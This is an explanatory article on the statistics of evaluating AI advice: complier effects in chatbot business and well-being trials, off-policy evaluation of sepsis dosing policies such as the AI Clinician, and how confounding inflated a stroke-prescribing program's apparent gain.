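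Confounding returns here because participants were randomly assigned to conversations but chose whether to act on them. Medical researchers know the problem from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, re-examined the 2,787 men in the placebo group. Men who took at least 80% of their dummy pills had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to survive five years than men who took fewer. The pills contained no drug, so the gap almost certainly reflects differences between the men. In the British trial, the hobby group similarly shows how much better followers do when the advice has nothing to do with their problems.

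Murray and Hernán removed most of the gap by adjusting for 39 characteristics recorded at the start and for changes in the men's health at later visits. Their estimates of the remaining gap ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points, with wide intervals. So adjustment can work when researchers have detailed records of why people stop following a treatment. A chatbot company typically knows what its users typed, but not which of them fell ill or lost a job the following week.

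### The effect of an offer and the effect of following it

Keeping everyone in their assigned group avoids the problem. The difference in average outcomes between everyone who was offered the advice and everyone who was not is the effect of the offer, or the intention-to-treat effect. A ministry deciding whether to give an assistant to every small business needs to know this effect. It is less useful to someone who intends to follow the advice, because the effect will be small if few people in the trial followed it, even if the advice is excellent.

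Under certain assumptions, a simple formula gives the effect of following the advice:

effect of following = effect of the offer / (share who follow with the offer − share who follow without it)

Suppose that researchers offer advice on paying off debt to 1,000 people and withhold it from another 1,000, some of whom find the same advice elsewhere. Because chance decided who got the offer, each group contains about the same mix of people:

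| | People in each group | Debt-free after a year, with offer | Debt-free after a year, without offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice either way | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Follow it only if offered | 500 | 190 | 160 |
| Never follow it | 400 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 300 |

The researchers cannot see the separate rows, because they do not know what each person would have done in the other group. They can see that 33% of the people with the offer and 30% of those without it became debt-free, so the effect of the offer is 3 points. They can also see that the offer raised the share who followed the advice by 50 points, from 10% to 60%. Dividing 3 by 0.5 gives 6 points, which matches the second row, where the success rate rises from 32% to 38%. The formula works because the offer changes nothing for the other 500 people, so the whole 3-point difference must come from the people in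 that row.

If the researchers had compared followers with non-followers among the people who got the offer, they would have found that 240 of 600 followers (40%) and 90 of 400 non-followers (22.5%) succeeded. That gap of 17.5 points is almost three times the real effect.

Statisticians use the term "compliers" for people who follow the advice only if offered it, and the 6 points are the complier average causal effect. The formula does not estimate what the advice would do for people who never follow it. It assumes that chance decided who got the offer, that one person's offer does not affect another's outcome, and that nobody follows the advice only when it is not offered. The offer must also change how many people follow the advice, preferably by a lot. If it raises the share who follow it by only 2 points, dividing by 0.02 multiplies any chance error by 50.

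The assumption most likely to fail for chatbots is that the offer affects outcomes only by getting people to follow the advice. Typing out a problem may help people think it through, even if they ignore the reply.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, applied the formula to 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. About half of the agents got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and drafted a solution, which they could send, edit or ignore. On an average day, agents with access used its suggestions in 29% of their chats. Access raised customers' ratings by 0.042 on a five-point scale, and the formula gives a rise of 0.184 for using the assistant in all chats rather than none. Agents who had access but never used the assistant showed no clear change in their results, which supports the assumption that access affected results only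 through use. Neither access nor use had a clear effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

In the Kenyan trial, 275 of the 322 owners with the assistant used it at least once, so dividing by 0.85 to estimate the effect on users raises the average effect only from 0.05 to 0.06. But some owners may have used the assistant without following its suggestions. Dividing instead by the share who carried out a suggestion would assume that the assistant had no effect on the others, which would be false if asking it questions had made them think harder about their businesses.

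The formula does not work for the British trial. Dividing by the 16-point difference in how often people reported following the advice would treat following a gardening tip as equivalent to following advice about a marriage. Well-being also differed between the groups right after the conversation, before anyone had time to act on the advice.

### What the comparison group gets

As Holland argued, an effect exists only relative to some alternative. Suppose 30% of people solve a certain problem without help, 31% with a written guide, 35% with last year's AI model, 36% with this year's model, and 36% after talking to a friend. The new model's effect is then 6 percentage points compared with no help, 5 compared with the guide, 1 compared with the old model, and zero compared with the friend. All four figures are correct, but only the last is useful to someone who has a friend to ask.

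Otis and colleagues gave the comparison group an online guide so that both groups would feel they had received something. This makes it less likely that owners with the assistant reported higher profits out of gratitude, or did better just because someone had taken an interest in them. But only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes to their business, so the trial in effect compared the assistant with almost no advice. It therefore cannot show whether the assistant is better than an experienced local trader.

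The hobby conversation in the British trial is a stricter comparison. Both groups spent 20 minutes with an attentive chatbot, so any difference should come from the subject and the advice. However, the trial had no group without a conversation, so if both kinds of conversation had helped equally, the personal advice would look useless. Scores in all the groups had returned to roughly their starting level by the follow-up, which makes a large lasting benefit unlikely, but nobody knows how people would have felt without talking to a chatbot.

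In J-PAL's *AI Saathi*, a pilot with women who run very small businesses in Pakistan, researchers plan to assign 200 participants to business advice, emotional support, both or neither. The four groups would let them separate the effect of the advice from the effect of having someone or something to talk to. With 50 people in each group, however, the pilot could detect only very large effects on profit.

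The comparison also changes over time. In 2023, 80% of the Kenyan owners had never used ChatGPT or a similar tool. If someone repeated the trial now, many owners in the comparison group would probably use a chatbot of their own, as Otis and colleagues expected. The measured effect of offering an assistant would then shrink even if its advice had improved.

### Gains and losses behind an average

If the split in the Kenyan results is real, giving the assistant to everyone made the weaker half of the owners nearly 10% worse off. A funder who saw only the average might conclude that the assistant was harmless. Offering it only to the stronger half would avoid those losses but widen the gap between the two halves.

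The opposite pattern appeared at Alibaba. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points among the fifth of agents rated lowest before the experiment and lowered them by 0.28 among the top fifth. Top agents with the assistant spent more time away in other chats and answered more slowly, which Ni and colleagues take as a sign that it disrupted their routine. The difference from Kenya could come from the task, since an agent handling a refund can often send a drafted reply unchanged, whereas a business owner has to choose among two dozen suggestions.

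However, the Alibaba figures for separate groups may be too large. If the effect in the fourth group was about zero, the five effects average 0.16, nearly four times the overall 0.042. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern across the groups, because some agents were in the bottom fifth only because of a run of unfair ratings. Ni and colleagues' main equation allows for one daily trend shared by all agents. If their analysis by fifths does the same, it would count part of the bottom group's natural recovery and part of the top group's decline as effects of the assistant.

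Other evidence does not support a general rule about who benefits either. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports on experiments in online retail. In many comparisons, the estimated gains were larger for smaller and newer sellers, but most of these differences could be due to chance.

Luettgau and colleagues looked for hidden harm by counting the people whose depression or anxiety became clearly worse, and found about 6% to 8% in every group, including the hobby group. This makes a large increase in harm unlikely, but the shares can also be similar when advice harms some people and helps about as many others. To detect this, researchers would need to identify in advance which kinds of people were likely to be harmed and which were likely to benefit, as Otis and colleagues tried to do using past profits.

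## Sepsis treatment advice scored from old hospital records

The trials in Kenya and Britain gave people AI advice and then measured what happened to them. In intensive care, untested advice about drug doses could kill, so researchers first use old records to estimate how patients would have fared under it. They call this off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule that maps each situation to a recommended action or to probabilities over actions, and the records come from doctors who followed their own policies rather than the one being evaluated. The best-known example is the evaluation of the AI Clinician, a program for treating sepsis that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues described in 2018. Its estimated benefit was very large, but few patients in such records happened to get the recommended doses from start to finish, and those few tend to be unusual.

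### How the AI Clinician chose doses

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat the drop in blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they differ widely in how much of each they give. Komorowski's team trained the AI Clinician on records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units in a separate American database.

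The team took up to 72 hours of data for each patient and divided them into four-hour steps. At each step, a clustering program used 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, to place the patient in one of 750 groups, called states. The team also divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, from none to the highest quarter of the doses that doctors had given, which made 25 possible actions. The reward came only at the end, and was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1%.

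The program then counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. From these counts it calculated which action in each state led to the highest expected reward, assuming it would also choose the best action at every later step. It ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so it could recommend only doses that doctors had used reasonably often.

In the second database, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated average reward of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. Without the discount, a score of V would mean a death rate of (100 − V)/200, so these scores would mean death rates of about 8% and 22%. The discount makes the result harder to believe, because a patient who survives after the full 18 steps earns only 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84. An average of 84.5 therefore implies that almost nobody would die, unless the estimate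 comes mostly from patients with short stays. The actual in-hospital death rate in that database was 16.4%.

### Reweighting patients who got the recommended doses

The AI Clinician's score came from a method called importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. The weights follow from the probability of each patient's history. Write b(a|s) for the probability that doctors give dose a to a patient in state s, and p for the probabilities that describe how patients change. A patient who passes through states s₁, s₂ and so on while receiving doses a₁, a₂ and so on has a history with probability

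P(doctors) = p(s₁) × b(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × b(a₂|s₂) × …

Under the new policy, e(a|s) replaces b(a|s) at each step. The p terms stay the same, because a patient's body responds to the dose and not to whoever chose it. They therefore cancel when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves the patient's weight:

w = [e(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁)] × [e(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂)] × …

If a history is four times as likely under the new policy as under the doctors' policy, it appears in the records a quarter as often as it should, and counting it four times corrects for that. With n patients and a final reward G for each, the plain estimator is

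V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

Suppose 100 patients in the same state each need a single decision. Doctors gave 20 of them a high dose, and 15 of the 20 survived. An evaluation of a policy that gives everyone the high dose would weight each of the 20 by 1/0.2 = 5 and the other 80 by zero. The estimated survival rate is (5 × 15)/100, or 75%.

The plain estimator is right on average if three conditions hold. First, doctors must sometimes have given every dose that the new policy would give, because a dose that nobody gave has no outcomes to reweight. This condition is called overlap. Second, the recorded state must contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' chances, which nobody can verify from the records alone. Third, researchers must accurately estimate b, the doctors' probabilities. If the estimate is 10% too low at each of ten steps, the errors multiply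 and the weight is almost three times too large.

### Why thousands of records can shrink to ten

A policy that always recommends one particular dose in each state gives zero weight to any patient who received a different dose at any step. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each step, the chance that they match it ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Among 10,000 patient histories, only about ten would match. The number depends heavily on how often doctors agree with the policy and on how many decisions they make:

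| Chance of agreement at each step | Matches in 10,000 histories, 10 decisions | Matches in 10,000 histories, 18 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 282 | 16 |
| 90% | 3,487 | 1,501 |

Ten patients are too few to estimate a death rate with any precision. If two of them died, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The plain estimator can also give impossible answers. Each matching history in the ten-decision example has a weight of 1,024. If 15 histories happened to match instead of ten, and all 15 patients survived, the estimate would be 15 × 1,024 × 100/10,000, or about 154, although the highest possible reward is 100. The weighted estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

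V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

The result always lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the data, but it is biased in small samples. The bias disappears as the number of patients grows. Komorowski's team used a version of this estimator and let the policy choose something other than its recommended dose 1% of the time, so that no history had a weight of exactly zero. This added little information because, other things being equal, a history with one different dose counted about 1/2,400 as much as a complete match.

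The effective sample size measures how much information remains. If rewards vary from patient to patient with variance σ², the simple average of n patients has variance σ²/n. A weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of w²)/(sum of w)². Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of ten, no matter how many other patients have zero weight. Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of only about 1.5 (100/66), because one patient's outcome almost determines the result.

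### Predicting outcomes for patients who did not match

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for complete matches by training a model to predict rewards. Q(s, a) is the expected final reward if a patient in state s receives dose a now and the new policy chooses every later dose. The method starts with a rough guess for Q. For every recorded step, in which a patient in state s received dose a, earned reward r and moved to state s′, it calculates a target:

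target = r + γ × (average of Q(s′, a′) over the doses a′ that the new policy would choose)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.99 in the AI Clinician. The method then fits Q to these targets, recalculates the targets with the improved Q and repeats. Each round carries information about survival one step further back in time. The policy's estimated value is the average of Q over the patients' first states, using the doses the policy would choose there.

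This approach can use data from the first day of a patient's treatment even if the doctors departed from the policy on the second day. But it needs a state that summarises everything relevant in the patient's history, and a model that predicts accurately for doses that doctors seldom gave. The second requirement is hard to meet because a program that chooses the dose with the highest predicted reward tends to choose doses whose benefits the model overestimates.

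The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For one decision, the estimate for each patient is

(predicted reward under the new policy) + w × (actual reward − predicted reward for the dose given)

In the earlier example, suppose a model predicts that 90% of patients would survive with the high dose. Of the 20 patients who received it, 75% survived, so the prediction was too high by 0.15. Weighting their errors by 5 and averaging over all 100 patients gives 5 × 20 × (−0.15)/100 = −0.15, so the corrected estimate is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. For a sequence of decisions, the calculation works backwards from the last step and replaces the actual reward with the reward at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

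The estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right, which is why it is called doubly robust. If both are slightly wrong, it can be badly off. Over many steps, the correction multiplies the same ratios as before, so poor overlap makes the estimate unstable. If the records omit something that affected both treatment and survival, the model and the weights will both be wrong.

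### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested these methods on sepsis records from the Boston hospital. The co-authors included Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team. The tests used four-hour steps and 25 actions, and most also used 750 states, so the policy they evaluated closely resembled the AI Clinician.

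Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received every dose that the learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for patients in general. The estimate therefore depended on a few people with very short stays, which could also explain why the AI Clinician's score implied almost no deaths. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients. Gottesman and colleagues counted every patient with a weight above zero, so the effective sample size can only be the same or lower.

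The plain estimator produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The weighted version gave more realistic values but appeared to favour never treating anyone. Under a policy of no treatment, only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors have any weight, and most of them were less ill to begin with. In principle, the few very sick patients who went untreated should have large weights that correct for this, but a small sample may not include any.

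The recommendations were also unstable. In a simpler version with 100 states, the team repeated the clustering with different random starting points, and the resulting policies recommended the same dose only 26% of the time. A patient's recommended treatment would therefore depend on the random starting point, though some of the disagreement would be harmless if several doses worked about equally well.

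As further evidence, Komorowski's team reported that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Deaths plotted against the difference in dose formed a U with its lowest point near zero. This is like comparing people who followed advice with people who did not, except that nobody here had seen the advice. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar U when they replaced the AI's recommendations with random doses or with no treatment. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so patients whose doses are far above almost any set of low recommendations die more often.

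### Whether the AI Clinician avoided difficult cases

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, saw a warning sign in the AI Clinician's published results. Komorowski's team had built 500 versions of the model and estimated the value of several policies in each. In most versions, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter and colleagues point out that almost two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so a policy of giving no drugs would often have matched what doctors did for healthier patients.

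They also tried to reproduce the method with 5,366 patients who all received both fluids and vasopressors. The best learned policy scored 40, which they translate into a death rate of about 30%, compared with an actual rate of 40%. But for one patient they examined, the policy advised no treatment for several hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65.

Jeter and colleagues argue that importance sampling keeps a program from being penalized for hard cases. If doctors treat a very sick patient aggressively and the patient dies, the method gives that death almost no weight when scoring a policy that would have chosen a different treatment. This criticism is fair when the effective sample size is a few dozen patients. When overlap is good, the formula does not have this flaw, because some equally sick patients will have received the policy's choice and their outcomes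 will count heavily. The reproduction is weaker evidence about the AI Clinician itself, because it used sicker patients and one-hour steps, and a single patient's chart cannot show how often the policy would leave low blood pressure untreated.

### When the order of events gets lost

Vasopressors act almost immediately, so within a single four-hour step a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug and the pressure can recover. As Jeter and colleagues note, the averaged record may then show a patient with normal blood pressure receiving a vasopressor, and a program could learn that this is good practice.

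In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) found that 43 of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed had converted records into fixed time steps. They cite a 2026 finding in *npj Digital Medicine* that pairing a dose with measurements from the same step risks giving the program future information, because some of those measurements were taken after the dose and may reflect its effect. The recommended fix is to pair each dose with measurements from the previous step.

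However, that repair can reverse cause and effect. Suppose a nurse measures high blood sugar at 10:10 and a doctor raises the patient's insulin at 10:24. If both fall in a step that begins at 10:00, the program pairs the dose with readings from before 10:00, and the high reading appears to come after the extra insulin. Insulin then appears to have raised the patient's blood sugar. In records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin, the typical delay between a high reading and an increase in insulin was 14 minutes. Frost and colleagues found that fixed steps reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the readings and insulin changes they paired this way.

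They then compared each policy's estimated value with its true performance in a simulated trial on 30 virtual patients with diabetes. The training records came from a program that simulated a competent doctor making decisions at irregular intervals. Policies trained on the original records with two standard methods did better than this simulated doctor. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than those trained on the original records, by up to 60%. Fitted Q-evaluation was reasonably accurate on the original records, but on the four-hour data it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved.

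The virtual patients had diabetes, not sepsis, and the intervals between decisions were random, whereas real doctors return sooner when a patient gets worse. The size of the error may therefore differ in real sepsis records. But the simulation shows that when an evaluation uses the same distorted data as the policy it checks, it can repeat the policy's mistakes.

One remedy is to use shorter steps. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. But dividing 72 hours into one-hour steps creates 72 decisions instead of 18, and doctors may depart from the policy at each one. Frost and colleagues instead recommend keeping the actual decision times and using methods that allow for unequal gaps between them.

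### When to start vasopressin

Asking a narrower question can improve overlap. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) covers only when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving another vasopressor, norepinephrine. At each hour, the policy had two options instead of 25. The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The team developed the policy on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients elsewhere.

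The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. The policy scored better than the doctors' decisions on the weighted estimator. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

These results cover many more hospitals than the early work on the Boston records, but they depend on choices that have little to do with medicine. The result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, or when they gave equal weight to each part of the reward, which combined survival with measures such as blood pressure and organ function. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). Overlap was also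 limited despite the simpler question. The policy and the doctors would both start vasopressin at some point for 2,362 patients, but they chose the same hour in only 14% of these cases. The team says the policy would need to be tested in randomised trials before it is used at the bedside.

### Language models as dosing advisers

An evaluator usually cannot calculate the importance weights for a chatbot's treatment advice, because the chatbot does not give the probability of every dose it might have suggested. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, solved this by restricting a language model's output to the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. They trained it to imitate doctors, drew eight suggestions from it at each step and had a separate numerical model choose the one with the highest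 predicted value. A formula then gives the exact probability that the whole system will recommend each dose.

They tested the system on 500 patients from the Boston database, with rewards between −1 for death and 1 for survival:

| | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Language-model system | 0.881 | 0.685 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | 0.395 |

The doubly robust advantage over doctors was 0.214, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the doubly robust and fitted Q methods more informative than either estimate alone, because the methods tend to fail in different ways. Both methods score the system above doctors, but by different amounts. The average patient had about ten decisions, so a policy that saved everyone would score about 0.92 after discounting. On that scale, the doubly robust estimates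 imply that deaths would fall from about 14% to 2%, and the fitted Q estimates imply a fall from about 19% to 13%. Pei and colleagues do not present their scores as changes in mortality, but the conversion is a useful check, and a fall to 2% is very hard to believe.

The score for random doses is outside the possible range, which shows how unstable the weights were. Pei and colleagues limited the ratio at each step to between 1/20 and 20, and almost half of the ratios for their eight-suggestion policies fell outside those limits. They report a low effective sample size for every policy that departed from the doctors' estimated behaviour. At a hospital in Beijing, the advantage shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. After an adjustment for overlap, even a policy that started from random vasopressor doses scored the same as the doctors there on the doubly robust estimate. The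 language model contributed little to the estimated gain, since the same selection method also raised the fitted Q estimate when a simpler numerical model made the suggestions.

### What scores from records can support

Off-policy evaluation works best for small changes to what doctors already do. Suppose doctors choose equally between two doses at each of ten steps. Evaluating a policy that always gives the first dose reduces 10,000 patients to an effective sample of about ten. A policy that raises the chance of the first dose from 50% to 60% gives each step a ratio of 1.2 or 0.8, so the effective sample size is 10,000/1.04¹⁰, or about 6,800. The smaller change will probably have a smaller effect, but the records contain enough information to look for it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that these methods are most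 reliable for refining existing practice, not for discovering new treatments.

An evaluator can rank two policies more reliably when they recommend similar doses. Their estimates then draw on mostly the same patients with similar weights, so much of the chance error cancels in the comparison. Policies that differ greatly may draw on entirely different patients, and the ranking may then reflect which patients were healthier.

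A poor score is a good reason to drop a policy if overlap is adequate. A high score is a weaker reason to adopt one, because developers usually try many policies and keep the ones that score best, including some that score well because of errors. Evaluators can test their own method by scoring policies that are almost certainly bad, such as random doses or no treatment. If these score as well as the doctors' decisions, the method cannot distinguish good policies from bad ones in those records. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data and found that random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on the estimator and the reward.

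A randomised trial would avoid these problems, but trials of such policies are rare in any field. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published from 2016 to 2026, and only three had tested a policy prospectively in people, for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery. The review therefore contains no randomised trial of a learned policy for sepsis, although a sample of 50 studies could have missed one.

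The number of patients needed is not the main reason for the shortage of trials, because deaths from sepsis are common, unlike the rare outcomes in Penda's clinics. The usual formula gives about 5,100 patients per group to detect a fall in hospital deaths from 16.4% to 14.4%. If the AI Clinician could reduce deaths from 22% to 8%, as its scores suggest before discounting, about 100 patients per group would be enough to show it.

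## Stroke prescribing advice whose apparent gain came from confounding

Doctors make many decisions about each sepsis patient, so few patients happen to get a new policy's recommended dose every time. A Korean stroke registry should make this less of a problem, because it is large and records only two prescribing decisions per patient. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used the registry to evaluate a program that recommends drugs after a stroke. Most of the program's apparent advantage over physicians disappeared once Rhee adjusted for how ill the patients had been on arrival.

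### A small gain that shrank

The registry covers 129,033 admissions to 20 specialist hospitals. Rhee analysed 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. For each patient, the program chose among six options in the acute phase and again at discharge. The options included a pair of antiplatelet drugs, which stop platelets from clumping, and an anticoagulant, which slows clotting, with or without a statin to lower cholesterol.

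The main outcome was disability three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The reward was minus the score divided by six, with an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for a score of 0 or 1. A second version also subtracted 0.2 if the patient got clearly worse within 72 hours. Because the program's choices often differed from the doctors', importance sampling left an effective sample size of only 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation instead.

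| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Disability, adjusted for prognosis | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration, both adjusted | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 | 0.291 |

A difference of 0.167 equals one point on the disability scale, so the largest gain in the table is only about 0.06 of a point. The p-value of 0.0002 comes from 15 runs on overlapping parts of the same data, so it indicates that the result was stable from run to run but cannot rule out a bias that all the runs share.

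### How a policy can profit from healthier patients

Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises when doctors choose treatments partly according to how ill a patient is. In the earlier aspirin example, it made a useful drug look harmful. It can also make a policy look good because the policy recommends the treatments that healthier patients happened to get.

Suppose drugs A and B work equally well. Half the patients are mild cases, who will score 1 on the disability scale with either drug, and half are severe cases, who will score 3. Doctors give A to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones. The average score is then 1.4 among patients who got A and 2.6 among those who got B. An evaluator who cannot tell mild cases from severe ones will predict that giving everyone A would lower the average from 2.0 to 1.4, although it would change nothing.

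To remove this distortion, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 recorded features, leaving out treatments. Its predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then replaced each patient's disability score with the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In the example, that difference is zero for every patient, so drug A's false advantage disappears.

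Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding", because the outcome used as a reward reflects how ill the patient was to begin with. Severity in the reward is harmless if the evaluator fully adjusts for it. If two policies would give a patient scores of 2.8 and 3.0, the gap is 0.2 whether or not the evaluator first subtracts a prediction made at admission. A large change in the estimate after this subtraction therefore suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully accounted for severity, possibly because it used only 421 features.

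### Isolating the source of the gain

Rhee adjusted the two parts of the reward separately and together, in a two-by-two design:

| | Unadjusted deterioration penalty | Adjusted deterioration penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted disability score | 0.0101 | about 0.006 |
| Adjusted disability score | −0.0065 | 0.0025 |

The figure of 0.006 follows from the average effects that Rhee reports. Adjusting the disability score lowers the estimate by an average of 0.0101 across the two columns (p = 0.001). Adjusting the deterioration penalty lowers the estimate in the top row but raises it in the bottom row. Most of the apparent gain therefore came through the disability score. Rhee puts that score's share of the gain at 218.6%, because adjusting it alone lowers the estimate by 0.0167, more than twice the total fall of 0.0076.

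A share above 100% is also a reason for caution. With only the disability score adjusted, the program looks worse than the physicians, and the interval excludes zero. If the adjustment only removed bias, all the estimates should move towards the same true value. But Rhee also retrained the program on each reward, so the estimates are for somewhat different policies, and the adjusted disability score left out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery.

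The one-year analysis is easier to interpret because neither version of its disability score included that penalty or bonus. Among 35,744 patients followed for a year, the estimated gain was 0.0133 (p = 0.001) before adjustment and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after it. These patients came from the same registry, and nearly all were also in the first analysis, so the result extends the finding to a later outcome but does not independently replicate it.

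### How much the adjustment can prove

Rhee describes the adjustment as a diagnostic stress test, not a causal remedy. The adjustment can remove real benefits along with bias. If nearly all severe patients get a drug that helps them, the model's predictions for these patients reflect their outcomes with the drug, so subtracting the predictions removes part of the drug's benefit. When Rhee added benefits of known size to simulated outcomes, the adjusted scores recovered only about three-quarters of them. Correcting for this loss would raise the estimate from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, still less than 3% of a point on the disability scale.

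The loss could be larger if the prediction model used information from after treatment began. Rhee describes the model's features as available at admission. But disability at discharge and length of stay were among the features removed to reach the program's 421, and Rhee mentions no such removal for the prediction model. If the model used disability at discharge, the adjustment would have removed much of any benefit that came from the first prescribing decision.

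The study also has a single author, an employee of the medical AI company JLK, and other researchers need permission to check the patient records. The hospitals already followed guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, received anticoagulants, which left little room for advice to improve prescribing. The evidence that the original gain was unreliable is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program had no benefit.

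### Unmeasured confounding and the E-value

Rhee's adjustment cannot correct for confounding from factors missing from the records, such as a doctor's impression that a patient was too frail for an anticoagulant. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) tests its method on a well-known case of such unmeasured confounding, hormone therapy after the menopause. In the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, women on hormones had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the randomised part, hormones increased heart disease, and the researchers stopped that arm early. One likely explanation is that women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better.

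The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose that, after adjustment, patients who ignore an AI model's advice die twice as often as those who follow it. The E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden factor such as frailty could explain the whole difference if it were 3.4 times as common among those who ignored the advice and multiplied their risk of death by 3.4. If either number were smaller, the other would have to be larger. For a risk ratio of 1.1, the E-value is only about 1.4.

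The gain of 0.0101 mostly disappeared after adjustment for recorded features, although Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.4 for it, which seems to make hidden confounding very unlikely. Rhee explains that an E-value concerns factors missing from the records, on the assumption that the analysis has dealt with the recorded ones.

A more basic problem is that the E-value formula needs a risk ratio that measures the size of the effect, but Rhee used exp(estimate/standard error), which also depends on the precision of the estimate. With enough data, even a trivial effect would get an enormous E-value. The same gain had an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 runs Rhee treated as independent.

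VanderWeele and Ding, who introduced the E-value in 2017, suggested a different conversion for differences in averages: RR ≈ exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference in standard deviations. Disability scores in the registry had a standard deviation of 1.7, so a gain of 0.06 points gives a d of 0.036, a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. Calculated this way, the E-value would have been a clear warning that a very weak hidden factor could produce the gain.

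### Bounds for limited hidden confounding

Researchers can ask how much confounding would overturn a result, or they can assume a limit on confounding and calculate the best and worst values a policy could have. Kallus and Zhou call this limit Γ, the most that hidden factors can multiply or divide the odds that a patient gets a given treatment. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose doctors gave a drug to 50 of 100 patients whose records look alike. Forty of them survived, compared with 35 of the other 50. The usual estimate is that 80% would survive if everyone got the drug, compared with 75% now. If Γ is 2, each patient's true chance of getting the drug could have been anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, so the importance weight for each treated patient is between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2. In the worst case, every treated patient who survived has a weight of 1.5 and every treated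 patient who died has a weight of 3, so the estimate is 60/(60 + 30), or 67%. In the best case, the weights are reversed and the estimate is 89%.

This range includes 75%, so the drug might not help at all. The lower bound stays above 75% only while Γ is below about 1.33. More patients would reduce chance error but would not remove this uncertainty.

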